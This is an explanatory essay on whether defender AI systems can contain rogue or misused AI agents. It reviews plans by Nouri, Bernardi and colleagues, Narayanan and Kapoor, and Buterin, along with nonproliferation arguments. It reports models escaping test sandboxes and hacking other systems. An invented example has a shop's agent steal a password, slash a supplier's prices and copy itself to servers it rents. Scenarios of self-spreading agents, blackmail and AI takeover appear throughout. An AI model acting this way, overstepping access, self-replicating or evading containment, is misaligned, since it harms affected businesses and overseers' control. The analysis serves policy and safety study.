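# Can aligned AI systems contain rogue or misused AI agents?

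## What it means for one AI system to contain another

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can take a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction. A chatbot asked about flights to Lisbon answers with text, but an agent can buy the ticket, enter the trip in a calendar and cancel a meeting that clashes with it. Agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for. In July 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems, according to Egan's *Godfather of AI* (CNN, 2026).

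One proposed remedy for harmful AI agents is a defender system, an AI system that people use to find, block or remove such agents and to repair the damage. Defender systems can also be used against people who use AI to do harm. A spam filter is a much simpler and only loosely related example. How far people could rely on defender systems against very capable agents is an open question, and plans for the spread of AI would turn out quite differently depending on the answer.

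### What an agent consists of

An agent needs model weights, computing power, tools and credentials to act. Removing any one of them stops the agent, or at least stops it from doing harm, so a defender can target any of the four.

A model's weights are the numbers its developer produces by training it. They are stored in a very large file, and whoever has the file has the model. Destroying every copy stops the model permanently, but it is hard to be sure that none remain, since a copy works exactly as well as the original and can sit unnoticed on a disk. Many agents do not hold the weights. They are fairly short programs that send requests to a model on someone else's machines, and the owner of those machines can refuse the requests.

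Someone also has to run the weights on a computer. The strongest models need specialized chips, which are expensive and mostly sit in data centers with owners, electricity bills and customer records. A cloud company (a firm that rents out its machines) can shut down the machine an agent runs on, but the agent may be running on several. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio pointed out in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that an AI system on one computer can copy itself to any number of others it has access to.

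An agent acts through tools, such as a web browser, an email account, a program that runs code, or a payment service. Without them, it can only produce text. Containment can limit these tools, for example with a firewall that blocks outgoing traffic or a rule that a person must approve each payment.

Credentials are the passwords, access keys and card numbers that make other systems accept an agent's requests. Revoking them is often the easiest step, because whoever issued a credential can cancel it without knowing where the agent is. Revocation works less well against an agent that can get new credentials. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hostile AI that spreads to every server it can hack and hires people with money from hacked accounts. Such an agent would be replacing its resources while defenders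 took them away.

The four parts usually have different owners. A developer may hold the weights, a cloud company the machines, an employer the email account and a bank the card. Each can act on its own part and sees little of the others.

### Keeping an agent in, and stopping one that is out

Developers test agents in a sandbox, a closed-off set of machines that should have no route to anything outside. Keeping the agent inside is prevention, though security engineers often call it "containment" too. This causes some confusion, because for defender systems, containment means stopping an agent that is already acting outside its permitted bounds.

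Prevention can fail while containment works, and vice versa. Much of the commentary on the summer's incidents was about prevention. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported a breach, and five days later OpenAI said that its own models had caused it during an evaluation, according to The Indian Express in *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called the year's incidents "totally preventable". In an interview summarized by Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, he said the agents were supposed to be in sandboxes, but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". If he is right, better sandboxes would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but how well anyone can find and stop agents after they escape is still an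 open question. Bengio, who is far more worried than LeCun about where AI is heading, also wanted prevention, and wrote that it was urgent to stop such situations from arising instead of cleaning up afterwards.

Prevention works only if the developer wants safeguards, however good the engineering. Someone who sets up an agent to do harm will not build any, so containment is the only option left for that agent.

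### Five steps

Containment takes five steps: detect, trace, cut off, remove and repair. An invented case shows what each involves. A garden furniture shop runs an agent that reorders stock at the lowest price it can find. The agent uses a model that the shop downloaded and keeps on a rented server. One weekend the agent does several things that nobody at the shop asked for. It finds a supplier's staff password in an old email thread, logs in to the supplier's price list and marks every parasol down to one cent. It also rents two more servers on the shop's card and copies itself to both.

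Containment requires detecting the bad behavior. The supplier's defender system compares new orders with old ones, so it easily flags an order for four hundred parasols at a cent each. If the agent had instead taken eight percent off the price, using a valid password and ordering for a regular customer, the order would have looked like an ordinary discount. A system strict enough to flag that order would also flag many honest ones.

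To trace the agent, the supplier starts with an account name and an internet address. It then has to ask the cloud company who rents the machine, and ask the shop what it put there. Tracing also means finding out how many copies exist. In this case there are three servers, and the shop learns of the two new ones only from its card statement.

To cut the agent off, the supplier cancels its password, the bank blocks its card and the cloud company disconnects its servers. They need to act at about the same time, because if only the original server goes down, the agent's copies on other servers will keep ordering parasols. A defender that disconnects the first server within seconds limits the damage there but loses the chance to see which other machines it communicates with.

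To remove the agent, someone must delete its program and weights from all three servers, because disconnecting a server leaves them in place. They must also close the accounts the agent opened and find anything that could start it again, such as a scheduled task or a nightly backup.

The supplier repairs the damage by restoring its prices, reversing the orders and changing its passwords. The parasols can go back to the warehouse, but if the agent had posted the supplier's customer list on the internet, nobody could undo that.

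AI has an obvious advantage in detecting and tracing, which largely involve reading many records quickly. Cutting off and removing depend more on permission, because the machines belong to someone. The furniture shop would consent at once, but otto.barten and Martin ask what happens when the owner of the offending AI refuses. They think that perhaps only an official police AI could then step in, and only if the offending AI was breaking the law.

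### Rogue agents, misused agents and the models under them

The shop's agent is a *rogue agent*, meaning that it pursues something neither its developer nor its operator authorized. If the shop's owner had told it to break into the price list, it would be a *misused agent*, one that does what its human operator wants when the operator wants to cause harm. The supplier would see the same order for parasols in both cases, but it probably could not count on the owner's help if the agent were misused.

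Some experts object to the word "rogue." Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, argued after the Hugging Face breach that blaming the agent's "recklessness" is a category error, because an artifact has no purposes apart from the specification, incentives and testing that its developers chose. In her view, talk of what a model wants shifts responsibility away from a business decision. LeCun makes a similar point more bluntly, saying that the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do. The definition above is compatible with both objections because it takes no position on whether an agent has a will and depends only on whether anyone authorized what it did. Dignum's point about who is responsible for the damage still stands.

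Bengio uses "rogue" differently. His "potentially rogue AI" is an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, which would exclude the parasol agent. The term also covers systems that people deliberately build to kill. A machine that faithfully serves a genocidal owner is rogue by Bengio's definition and misused by the definitions here.

That machine would also be *intent-aligned*, meaning that it tries to do what its operator wants, good or bad. Otto.barten and Martin note that some owners might even want their AI to take over because they believe it would run the world better. Alignment alone is therefore not enough for an AI to be used against dangerous AI, because its operator must also want the harm stopped.

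How much a defender can do depends a good deal on where the model runs. A *hosted model* stays with its provider, who can monitor its use, refuse requests and close accounts. The provider can cut off a misbehaving agent even if the agent's program has spread to a hundred machines, as long as they all still send their requests to that provider. An *open-weight model* has published parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it, and nobody can recall it. If the furniture shop had rented access to a hosted model, the provider could have cut off all three copies.

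The difference matters for *guardrails* too, the refusals and filters a provider adds to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. They are imperfect even on hosted models; Bengio observed that people found ways around ChatGPT's within a few months. A provider who hosts the model can fix them, but someone who downloads the weights can alter the model, including its refusals.

The last term, the *offense–defense balance*, comes from security studies. It refers to whether attacking or defending takes fewer resources and is more likely to succeed, which can differ between domains. otto.barten and Martin argue that offense has often won historically, because the defender has many weak points to secure and the attacker needs only one. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whom Egan quotes, made a similar point about AI in reply to the argument that defenders may have more resources. He said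 that the attacker has to succeed once and the defender every time, but added that the future is very uncertain.

Diffusion plans accept wide access to capable AI and rely on society's resilience, so they need defender systems to work. Nonproliferation plans keep the most dangerous models, or the means to build them, in few hands, on the assumption that defender systems will not work reliably enough.

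### "My good AI against your bad AI"

People usually credit LeCun with the popular form of the optimistic answer, which is that good AI will stop bad AI. He has said this several times over about a decade, and his reasons have changed.

Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (February 2016) quotes an early version of this idea from a Facebook post, which LeCun had placed between tags marking it as "not being really serious". LeCun wrote that if somebody built a malevolent general AI, the rest of us would need only build a narrow AI whose sole purpose was to destroy it. Given the same computing resources, the narrow AI would win because it could devote all of them to the fight, while its opponent had to spend some on taking over the world. Muehlhauser took LeCun's word that he wasn't being serious and didn't answer this argument, but he objected to the premise of malevolence. The people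 he knew were worried about AI systems that harm humans incidentally while pursuing some other goal.

In October 2019, LeCun argued on Facebook with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. The Next Web (2019) covered the argument as it happened, and the thread is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun claimed that a machine built only to stop an evil super-intelligent one "will win every time" if both have about the same computing power, because he thought a specialist always beats a generalist. He compared such defenders to police with jurisdiction only over AI systems, not to the military. LeCun's co-author Tony Zador imagined "protector robots" at least as well armed as the robots they guarded against. Russell called Zador's solution "frankly terrifying". In his summary of the debate, Bengio took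 Russell to mean that the defenders would carry weapons and could turn out to be misaligned themselves.

Both versions describe a one-on-one fight in which the defender already knows who its opponent is and where to find it, so they skip detection and tracing, the first two of the five steps. Chess computers are also weak evidence for the claim that "specialized machines always beat general ones." And LeCun himself made the argument conditional on the two sides having similar computing resources, but neither version gives a reason to expect that they would.

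LeCun's famous line about good and bad AI comes from a January 2024 interview with TIME, by which time the argument was about access to powerful models. Asked whether publishing them might help attackers more than defenders, LeCun said one could either keep the technology secret and hope that the bad guys never get it, or open it up as widely as possible so that progress is fast and they "always trail behind". He favored the second strategy, and said, "And then it's my good AI against your bad AI." He gave the same answer when asked about a human who deliberately programs an AI to dominate, adding that there would be "smarter, good AIs taking them down", as with police or armies. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would not have in a world of open models. LeCun replied that plenty of Americans already have access to very powerful weapons.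 He thereby conceded the point about the monopoly, but did not address whether the police could do their job without it.

Two months later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun described the idea as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He applied it to both rogue agents and ill-intentioned states, but this time he claimed less for the good side. He said bad people are "not going to have superior technology to the good people", which means their technology could still be just as good.

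The 2024 argument doesn't require specialized machines, but it does require the well-intentioned majority to stay ahead of bad actors, or at least level with them. LeCun's own account of how AI spreads suggests that staying ahead would be hard. He told Fridman that any breakthrough will reach everyone "really quickly", and gave the example of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, which others reproduced within three months. Rapid spread prevents a single bad actor from getting far ahead of everyone else, but it also lets bad actors catch up quickly. If they trail by three months, the good AI is smarter for only that long.

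## The case that many defender systems can contain a few attackers

LeCun's police analogy leaves open who would run the good AI, what it would do, and what happens if it loses. Four plans from 2024 to 2026 try to answer those questions. All four accept that capable AI will spread, some more willingly than others, and rely on defense to keep the damage tolerable. None depends on a good AI beating a bad one one-on-one, and most give AI a smaller role than LeCun did.

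### An AI guard in every substation

The plan nearest to LeCun's picture is in Nouri (2025), *To defend against malicious AI*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Nouri describes US policy on AI as resting on two pillars. One is export controls, which keep advanced chips away from China and other rivals. Nouri calls this "containment", but it is unrelated to stopping an agent that is already loose. The other is the guardrails that AI companies put on their own models. He would keep both but thinks neither is enough, because Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by networking hundreds of them together, and open models of comparable power are spreading on the code-sharing site GitHub, where nobody can enforce any rules.

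His third pillar is defensive AI. Each defender system would learn what normal activity looks like in one place, along with the patterns of known attacks. It would then flag whatever didn't fit and act on it, sometimes before anyone noticed a problem. In an electricity substation, it would look for code running silently or for odd voltages. In a laboratory that makes DNA to order, it would compare every requested sequence with a database of pathogen fragments and halt production on a match. The grid company or the laboratory would run the system. The federal government would pay for the research, help test the products so that buyers could trust them, and help small utilities and school systems install them.

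Banks and email providers already do something like this, and the banks' models flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds. Nouri also cites the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in which the US defense research agency DARPA had AI systems find and patch software flaws automatically. These are good precedents, but they address a fairly easy version of the problem. Banks see enormous numbers of honest payments and plenty of fraudulent ones, so their models can learn to recognize both. The first rogue agent in a substation may behave unlike anything in the records or pass for a maintenance engineer. Nouri admits that the tools for spotting AI-generated disinformation are falling behind.

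Defender systems would also have to be harder to attack than the things they protect, because a system with the authority to stop a laboratory or disconnect a substation would be an attractive target. Nouri wants the government to treat defender systems like any other national security asset, which includes paying friendly experts to try to break into them. He doesn't describe what should happen after a defender system misses something.

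### Stopping a harm at its later stages

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, assume that defenses will sometimes fail. They describe a harm as a chain with five links: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it, an initial harm occurs, and a wider impact follows. Policy for the strongest models mostly acts on development and spread, for example by filtering a model's answers or restricting who can have it. They want more work on adaptation, which means acting on the later links while taking as given which AI exists and who has it.

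Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write personalized phishing emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal and sell its secrets. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding its employees' names and contact details. It can make success less likely by training employees and letting very few of them see the secrets. It can limit the damage of a successful theft by planting false documents among the real ones. These measures, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, defense and remedy, don't require any AI.

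Bernardi and colleagues include defender systems among their nine recommendations. They recommend that governments encourage AI companies to build these systems and give other organizations access to them. The companies have the strongest models first, so those models might find and fix software flaws faster than widely available models could exploit them. For the same reason, Bernardi and colleagues want companies to release new models in stages. Helen Toner calls the time this provides an "adaptation buffer". Their other recommendations are mostly institutional measures, such as incident reporting, outside audits and criminal penalties for known harmful uses.

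They think society will have to adapt because training keeps getting cheaper. By one estimate, the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, twenty-nine organizations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. A government that wanted to control every model above a fixed level of ability would have to police more and more people, perhaps eventually including private individuals.

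Adaptation takes time. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its harms were common knowledge. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that this would be worst where the damage is permanent. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on models, so those controls remain the fallback.

### Ordinary security, improved with AI

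Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most controls on access to models are a mistake. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything and stayed under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user works in marketing or in fraud, because the fraud lies in what the user does with the email afterwards. Safeguards inside the model will therefore block honest work or fail to stop criminals. They would put the main defenses "downstream", where attacks reach their targets. For phishing, these are email filters, browser warnings, operating systems that block unauthorized access, and staff training, all of which already work against human fraudsters.

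They say the same secure infrastructure would also protect against rogue agents. They class an agent that "escapes" and copies itself as a form of misalignment, which they regard as by far the most speculative of the catastrophic risks. Their plan has a practical advantage here, since a well-secured hospital network keeps out criminal gangs, misused agents and rogue agents alike.

Defender systems in this plan are tools that security staff use. Google, for example, has added language models to its fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of strange input to see what breaks. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan treat fuzzers as an important precedent. Fuzzers have for years found flaws on a scale that no unaided human could match, and anyone, including criminals, could download them for free. Defenders still benefited more because they had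 fuller access to the software and more money. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful. When self-spreading malware was new, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

The 2026 essay replied to the writer Derek Thompson, who thought AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" rules on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan contrasted AI with nuclear weapons. Governments could enforce nuclear nonproliferation, at great expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they think adversaries can match the best models within months. A nonproliferation plan for AI would therefore delay adversaries by a few months, and governments that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps what researchers may publish. The plan would also fail all at once if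 somebody leaked a model's weights or found a much cheaper way to train one.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own plan depends on AI systems not becoming much more capable than people working with AI. They expect this to hold and find the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. The plan also needs governments to pay for resilience, and Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly pessimistic about this in the 2026 essay. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are under-defended, and they have little faith in the US federal government's ability to coordinate the many bodies that would have to protect them. Narayanan was more optimistic about society's readiness for catastrophic risks in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the original argument: "We have work to do but we're on track."

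Kapoor and Narayanan's best-known claim, that AI will spread slowly through the economy because organizations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, raises another difficulty. (The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this claim.) In 2026, they pointed out that attackers don't have to go through this slow process. If hospitals adopt AI as slowly as the 2025 essay predicts, they will probably be slow to adopt defender systems too, while attackers start using each new model immediately. The problem is smaller where a vendor can ship the protection in an automatic update, as browser makers already do, and larger for a substation with thirty-year-old equipment.

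### Defense with nobody in charge

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, distrusts powerful protectors about as much as he distrusts attackers. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) advocates "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority. Where attacking is easy, he expects either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who stays in power permanently. He therefore wants tools that keep people safe without the assumption that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

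Buterin considers how an AI might take over the world and proposes a defense against each route. Computer security protects against hacking, air filters and vaccines against an engineered plague, and better information tools against an AI that persuades people to submit. AI plays a smaller part in the defense against plague than in the other two. In his imagined pandemic of 2042, filters, pocket virus detectors and open-source vaccine recipes provide most of the protection, while AI assistants steer their owners to restaurants with clean air. Software developers would use AI to find bugs in their code before releasing it, and each person would have an AI that runs on their own device, is loyal to them alone, and helps them see through manipulation. An early version of this personal AI is a Taiwanese app that checks links and rumors on the user's phone.

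*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has a darker ending in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that defense looks hopeless in this ending because the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can surely install some sensors, germ-killing lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

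Buterin concludes that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else comes close. This is an argument against nonproliferation, because keeping the best AI in a few hands could remove the second-strongest AI, which everyone would need if the strongest one went wrong. He wants AI to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, but he doesn't think openness justifies speeding up progress at the frontier.

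A lot then depends on the gap between the leader and the rest. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, Buterin himself said that a balance among many AIs could easily be unstable, depending on how they grow. For example, if two AIs score 1.2 and 1.0 on an invented scale of ability and both double every year, the leader stays 20 percent ahead. But if ability speeds up progress, so that each AI's score is multiplied every year by one plus the score itself, the scores after three years are about 102 and 42, and the leader is 2.4 times as capable. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, perhaps from a better algorithm, where whoever gets there first also finds all the later improvements first. So even if he is right about which worlds people could defend, it remains uncertain whether ours is one of them.

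Buterin also lists three conditions for a successful defense against a hostile leading AI. The police and other security forces must not all answer to that AI. It must not be able to hack every country's defenses at once. It must not control information so completely that nobody sees a reason to resist. He is optimistic about hacking and persuasion, for reasons specific to software and media, but thinks control of the security forces could go either way.

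He sets a fairly low bar for success. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high probability that its attack would partly fail might deter it. This seems plausible for the AI in the scenario, but the risk of partial failure would be less of a deterrent to a terrorist with a misused agent, who might be satisfied with a partial success.

### Armor for the sheep

Buterin also argues that defenders should put more effort into protecting targets and less into hunting attackers, to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting every possible attacker requires an authority that can watch everyone, and none exists that all countries would accept. When one country builds the capacity to hunt attackers, its neighbors see it as a weapon and build their own. A powerful AI could also take over a surveillance system and use it against the people it was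 meant to protect.

Armor also works when nobody knows who the attacker is, so a well-protected target can do without detection and tracing, at least for a while. If the garden furniture supplier had required a code from a staff member's phone at each login, the AI agent could not have logged in with the stolen password alone, and nobody would have needed to work out that the intruder was an AI agent.

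But that agent would still be running on three servers and would still have the shop's bank card. It could try another supplier, or wait for this one to make a mistake. Buterin's approach leaves attackers running, so the defenses have to hold everywhere and indefinitely. He estimates that a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier, so the number of potential attackers would grow.

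### The plans side by side

| Plan | Who runs the defender systems | What the systems do | What must be true | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouri | Owners of grids, laboratories and platforms, with federal support | Watch for abnormal activity and block it | Attacks look abnormal, and nobody takes over the guards | Export controls and guardrails |
| Bernardi and colleagues | AI companies, and the organizations to which they give access | Find and fix flaws with stronger models than attackers have | Institutions respond before the damage is permanent | Limits on development and release |
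| Narayanan and Kapoor | Security staff, under human control | Find flaws, filter messages, screen orders, monitor other AI | No AI far outstrips people who use AI, and governments fund resilience | A change of course toward restrictions |
| Buterin | Individuals, software developers and local authorities | Find bugs, help people resist manipulation, run sensors | Nobody gets very far ahead of everyone else | Liability law and a pause on AI hardware |

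### The argument they share

Despite these differences, the case for the defenders is much the same in all four plans. It begins with the point that defenders will usually have more people, money and computing power than attackers, because few people want hackers in a hospital or a new plague. Defensive uses of fuzzers won out partly because the security industry paid for them. AI researchers have a more formal version of this idea, the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that a group with most of the resources can copy whatever strategy works for its rivals.

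Defenders can also use AI openly. A software company can give a hosted model its entire source code and run it for weeks. A criminal usually has to work from outside, and must hide his purpose from a provider that could close his account. This advantage disappears if developers make their models refuse all security work. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that defenders would then lose a powerful tool, while determined attackers could train their own.

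Defenders can also move first, by looking for flaws in a program before releasing it. Once they fix a flaw, no future attacker can exploit it. Buterin expects such checks to become routine if good bug-finding AI is available to everyone. Bernardi and colleagues propose staged release to give defenders a head start.

Finally, attackers need more than a model. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to buy materials, get access to specialized equipment and develop practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore recommend better screening of DNA orders and tighter tracking of dangerous materials, which would help against bioterrorists whether or not they use AI. A phisher has to find targets, get a message past the filters, fool a person and use the stolen password before anyone cancels it. Each step gives defenders another chance to stop the attack.

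This last step is a reply to Hinton's remark that the attacker has to succeed only once and the defender every time. Within a single attack, the attacker has to get past every obstacle, so the defender needs only one of them to hold. Hinton's remark does apply across many targets, because an attacker who fails at one hospital can try the next, and an AI agent can try a great many with little effort. Which side has the advantage depends on how many obstacles there are, how independent they are of each other and how easy it is to try again.

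The weakest part of the shared argument is its appeal to total resources. Google can protect itself, but its money doesn't protect a rural hospital unless somebody arranges for it to. Kapoor and Narayanan mention industry efforts such as Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, and call them important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted testing for schools, small businesses and local governments, and rewards for people who report flaws in systems outside the technology industry. All of this is feasible, and much of it is cheap compared with policing every AI developer in the world. But defenders don't get these advantages just because they outnumber attackers.

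### How much the plans ask of AI

Only Nouri's plan relies mainly on AI systems that act against attackers on their own. Without them, only the two pillars he considers inadequate would remain. Narayanan and Kapoor would lose some useful tools if defender systems proved unreliable, but most of their defenses are older than modern AI, as are most of the measures that Bernardi and colleagues recommend. Buterin falls in between. Some of his defenses, such as air filters, work without AI, but he assumes that a second-strongest AI will be available to build and install many of the others, and that people's own AI will help them against a much more persuasive one.

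As a result, most of this case is an argument that people with decent institutions and better tools can make attacks fail, which doesn't depend on aligned AI being able to contain rogue AI. The plans also give little detail on the steps between blocking intruders and repairing the damage. Nouri's guards would detect intruders and block them, and Bernardi and colleagues suggest many repair measures, including backup power and rehearsed plans for restarting an electricity grid. Tracing gets much less attention, although Bernardi and colleagues do mention identifiers and activity logs for AI agents. None of the four explains how anyone would find and delete all the copies of an agent that had spread.

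They also disagree about who should be in charge. Nouri wants Washington to help develop common standards and tested designs that many organizations can adopt, which would help a small utility with no security team. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when many applications rely on the same model, one flaw can expose them all. They would rather leave control at the lowest level possible. Buterin similarly worries about governments that "get lazy" and all depend on a single contractor such as Palantir.

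The plans also cover different attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, saying it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. Buterin considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects them to seek exemptions from any safety rule. So Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay offers little reassurance to anyone who shares his view.

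They differ most over what to do if defense starts to fail. Buterin would like a slower pace anyway, and proposes two stopgaps. One would extend legal liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe, so that everyone has a reason to secure their machines. The other is a special chip in industrial AI hardware that would stop the hardware from running unless three international bodies renewed their approval every week. By withholding approval, they could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Approval would apply to all of the hardware or none of it, to prevent exemptions for the military, so withholding it would switch off most of the defender systems in data centers along with the dangerous AI.

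Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and say that three of them, which include early warning systems and legal protection for researchers, would help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth includes open model releases and more competition. They acknowledge that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to pursue them cautiously and stay ready to change course. But a government that changed course would still have to deal with every open-weight model already released. The 2026 essay raises a similar problem. If governments don't invest in resilience, Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to resort to the emergency restrictions they oppose, at a point when those restrictions would cost more and achieve less.

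## The case that one unaligned model is enough

If emergency restrictions cost more and achieve less when they come late, one answer is to impose them early. Supporters of nonproliferation plans want that, and they would want it even if governments paid for resilience in full. They think that defenders could win almost every time and still lose everything. Their argument has four premises:

1. **Spread:** Capable models reach more and more people unless somebody prevents it.
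2. **Harmful use:** Among all those models, some will be unaligned, or will obey an owner who wants to do harm.
3. **Attacker's advantage:** In at least one domain, attacking is easier than defending, even against defenders with equally good AI.
4. **Permanence:** A successful attack in that domain does damage that nobody can undo.

If all four are true, a diffusion plan ends in catastrophe sooner or later, however well most defender systems work.

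Proponents of this view emphasize different premises. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use all four and argue hardest for the attacker's advantage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also use all four, but they treat unaligned AI as the default outcome and doubt that defense can hold everywhere. They write for their policy team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), not for the whole institute. In the online post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd assumes that AI reliably obeys its owners, so his argument needs only one vicious owner and a successful first strike. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks it hardly matters whether a person or a machine does the harm. He relies most on the possibility that there is some cheap and catastrophic technology for a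 very capable AI to discover.

### Spread, unless somebody prevents it

Barnett and Scher expect AI companies to build very advanced systems before they can protect them, and foreign governments to steal them. They also expect companies to publish the weights of highly capable models. Guardrails would not help much once a model has been stolen or published. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open-weight model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

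The diffusion side agrees that models will spread, and Kapoor and Narayanan use this point against nonproliferation, since restrictions that delay adversaries by a few months achieve very little. The nonproliferation argument therefore depends on the "unless" in its first premise. If nobody can prevent the spread, the other three premises are a reason to build the best defenses available, or to despair, but they don't support keeping models in few hands.

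Hendrycks and colleagues deal with this by aiming only to keep capable AI from terrorists and small pariah states, not from China. They think security good enough to stop the strongest states would take years and would drive out the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies. They propose that governments track every high-end AI chip, much as they track enriched uranium, and that companies guard their weights against well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees. Providers of hosted models would refuse dangerous requests, but would check who their customers are so that a working virologist could still get help. Countries would also agree never to publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

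This plan would leave most AI freely available, so it is easier to defend than a general clampdown. How long it could hold terrorists back depends on how quickly cheaper models catch up.

### One person is enough to start it

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an AI could turn on people because someone told it to. This is their answer to the many people who dismiss the danger because they can't see why an AI would. Someone has already instructed an agent, called ChaosGPT, to cause harm, though it made no progress. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine someone telling a far more capable agent without guardrails to "survive and spread". It might copy itself to scattered data centers and pay for them by theft, as North Korea has stolen billions through hacking. It might also blackmail people who got in its way.

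Such an agent would start out as a misused agent, but its owner might be no more able to stop it than anyone else. The argument therefore holds even if, as Narayanan and Kapoor object, AI systems escaping on their own is a speculative risk.

The rest of the story is weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the agent could hack humanoid robots, use them to spread biological weapons, and then slowly rebuild the infrastructure it needs. They call this one simplified scenario among many. But it requires robots that can keep power stations and chip factories running without people, which is a demanding assumption because they describe these robots as rudimentary.

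Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligent AI (one that outperforms people at nearly every mental task) to design a deadly virus. Nielsen thinks a well-aligned AI's refusal would be an unstable protection, because guardrails require people to agree about which truths are too dangerous to share, whereas building a machine that understands the world as well as possible is a clear goal. Armies and open-source developers will set different limits from a company with a consumer product, and they can use much the same techniques to do it.

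He also suspects that alignment research makes matters worse. His example is training on people's ratings of a model's answers, which made ChatGPT polite enough to become a huge commercial success. That success set off a race to build stronger systems. This claim is hard to test because nobody knows how fast the race would have gone otherwise, but his main point doesn't depend on it. If AI gives people destructive power, making each AI obedient still leaves that power with whoever gives the orders.

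The diffusion side accepts that some people want to do terrible things, but replies that wanting to is not enough. Both sides can cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as evidence. Aum had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. According to a historian whom Nielsen cites, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 and injured more than 5,000. Nielsen worries that AI will increase the supply of "apocalyptic competence". Kapoor and Narayanan would say that Aum failed because of the practical difficulty of making and spreading a weapon.

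### When every AI obeys its owner

Herd's version is the most unsettling for anyone who hopes aligned AI will be the solution, because alignment works in his scenario. Companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can, and it follows orders. The first group to have one could use it to stop everyone else from building another, called a "pivotal act". But that would be risky and might kill people, so the group hesitates. More groups then get AGI, until some owner tells theirs to hide, build its own factories, improve itself and take over.

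Herd describes this as a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. Suppose two groups each score 3 if both hold off and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker scores 5 and its victim 0. Each group scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, but both score lower if both attack than if both hold off. With only one round, nobody can punish an attacker later.

These scores assume that each group prefers conquering the world to sharing it. A group that values conquest at only 2 would do better not to attack, as long as it trusts the other not to attack either. Most owners are probably like this. But one owner who prefers conquest is enough to start a war, and each new owner makes it more likely that there is one. The peaceful owners also have a reason to strike first if they suspect that such an owner exists.

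A commenter on the post pointed out that if the first attack wins, a pivotal act should be feasible too, because the attack is itself a pivotal act. Herd conceded that both take the same capabilities, but replied that decent people would hesitate where vicious ones would not, so the worst owner would probably move first. This is plausible, but it changes the argument from a claim about technology to a claim about who is more willing to act.

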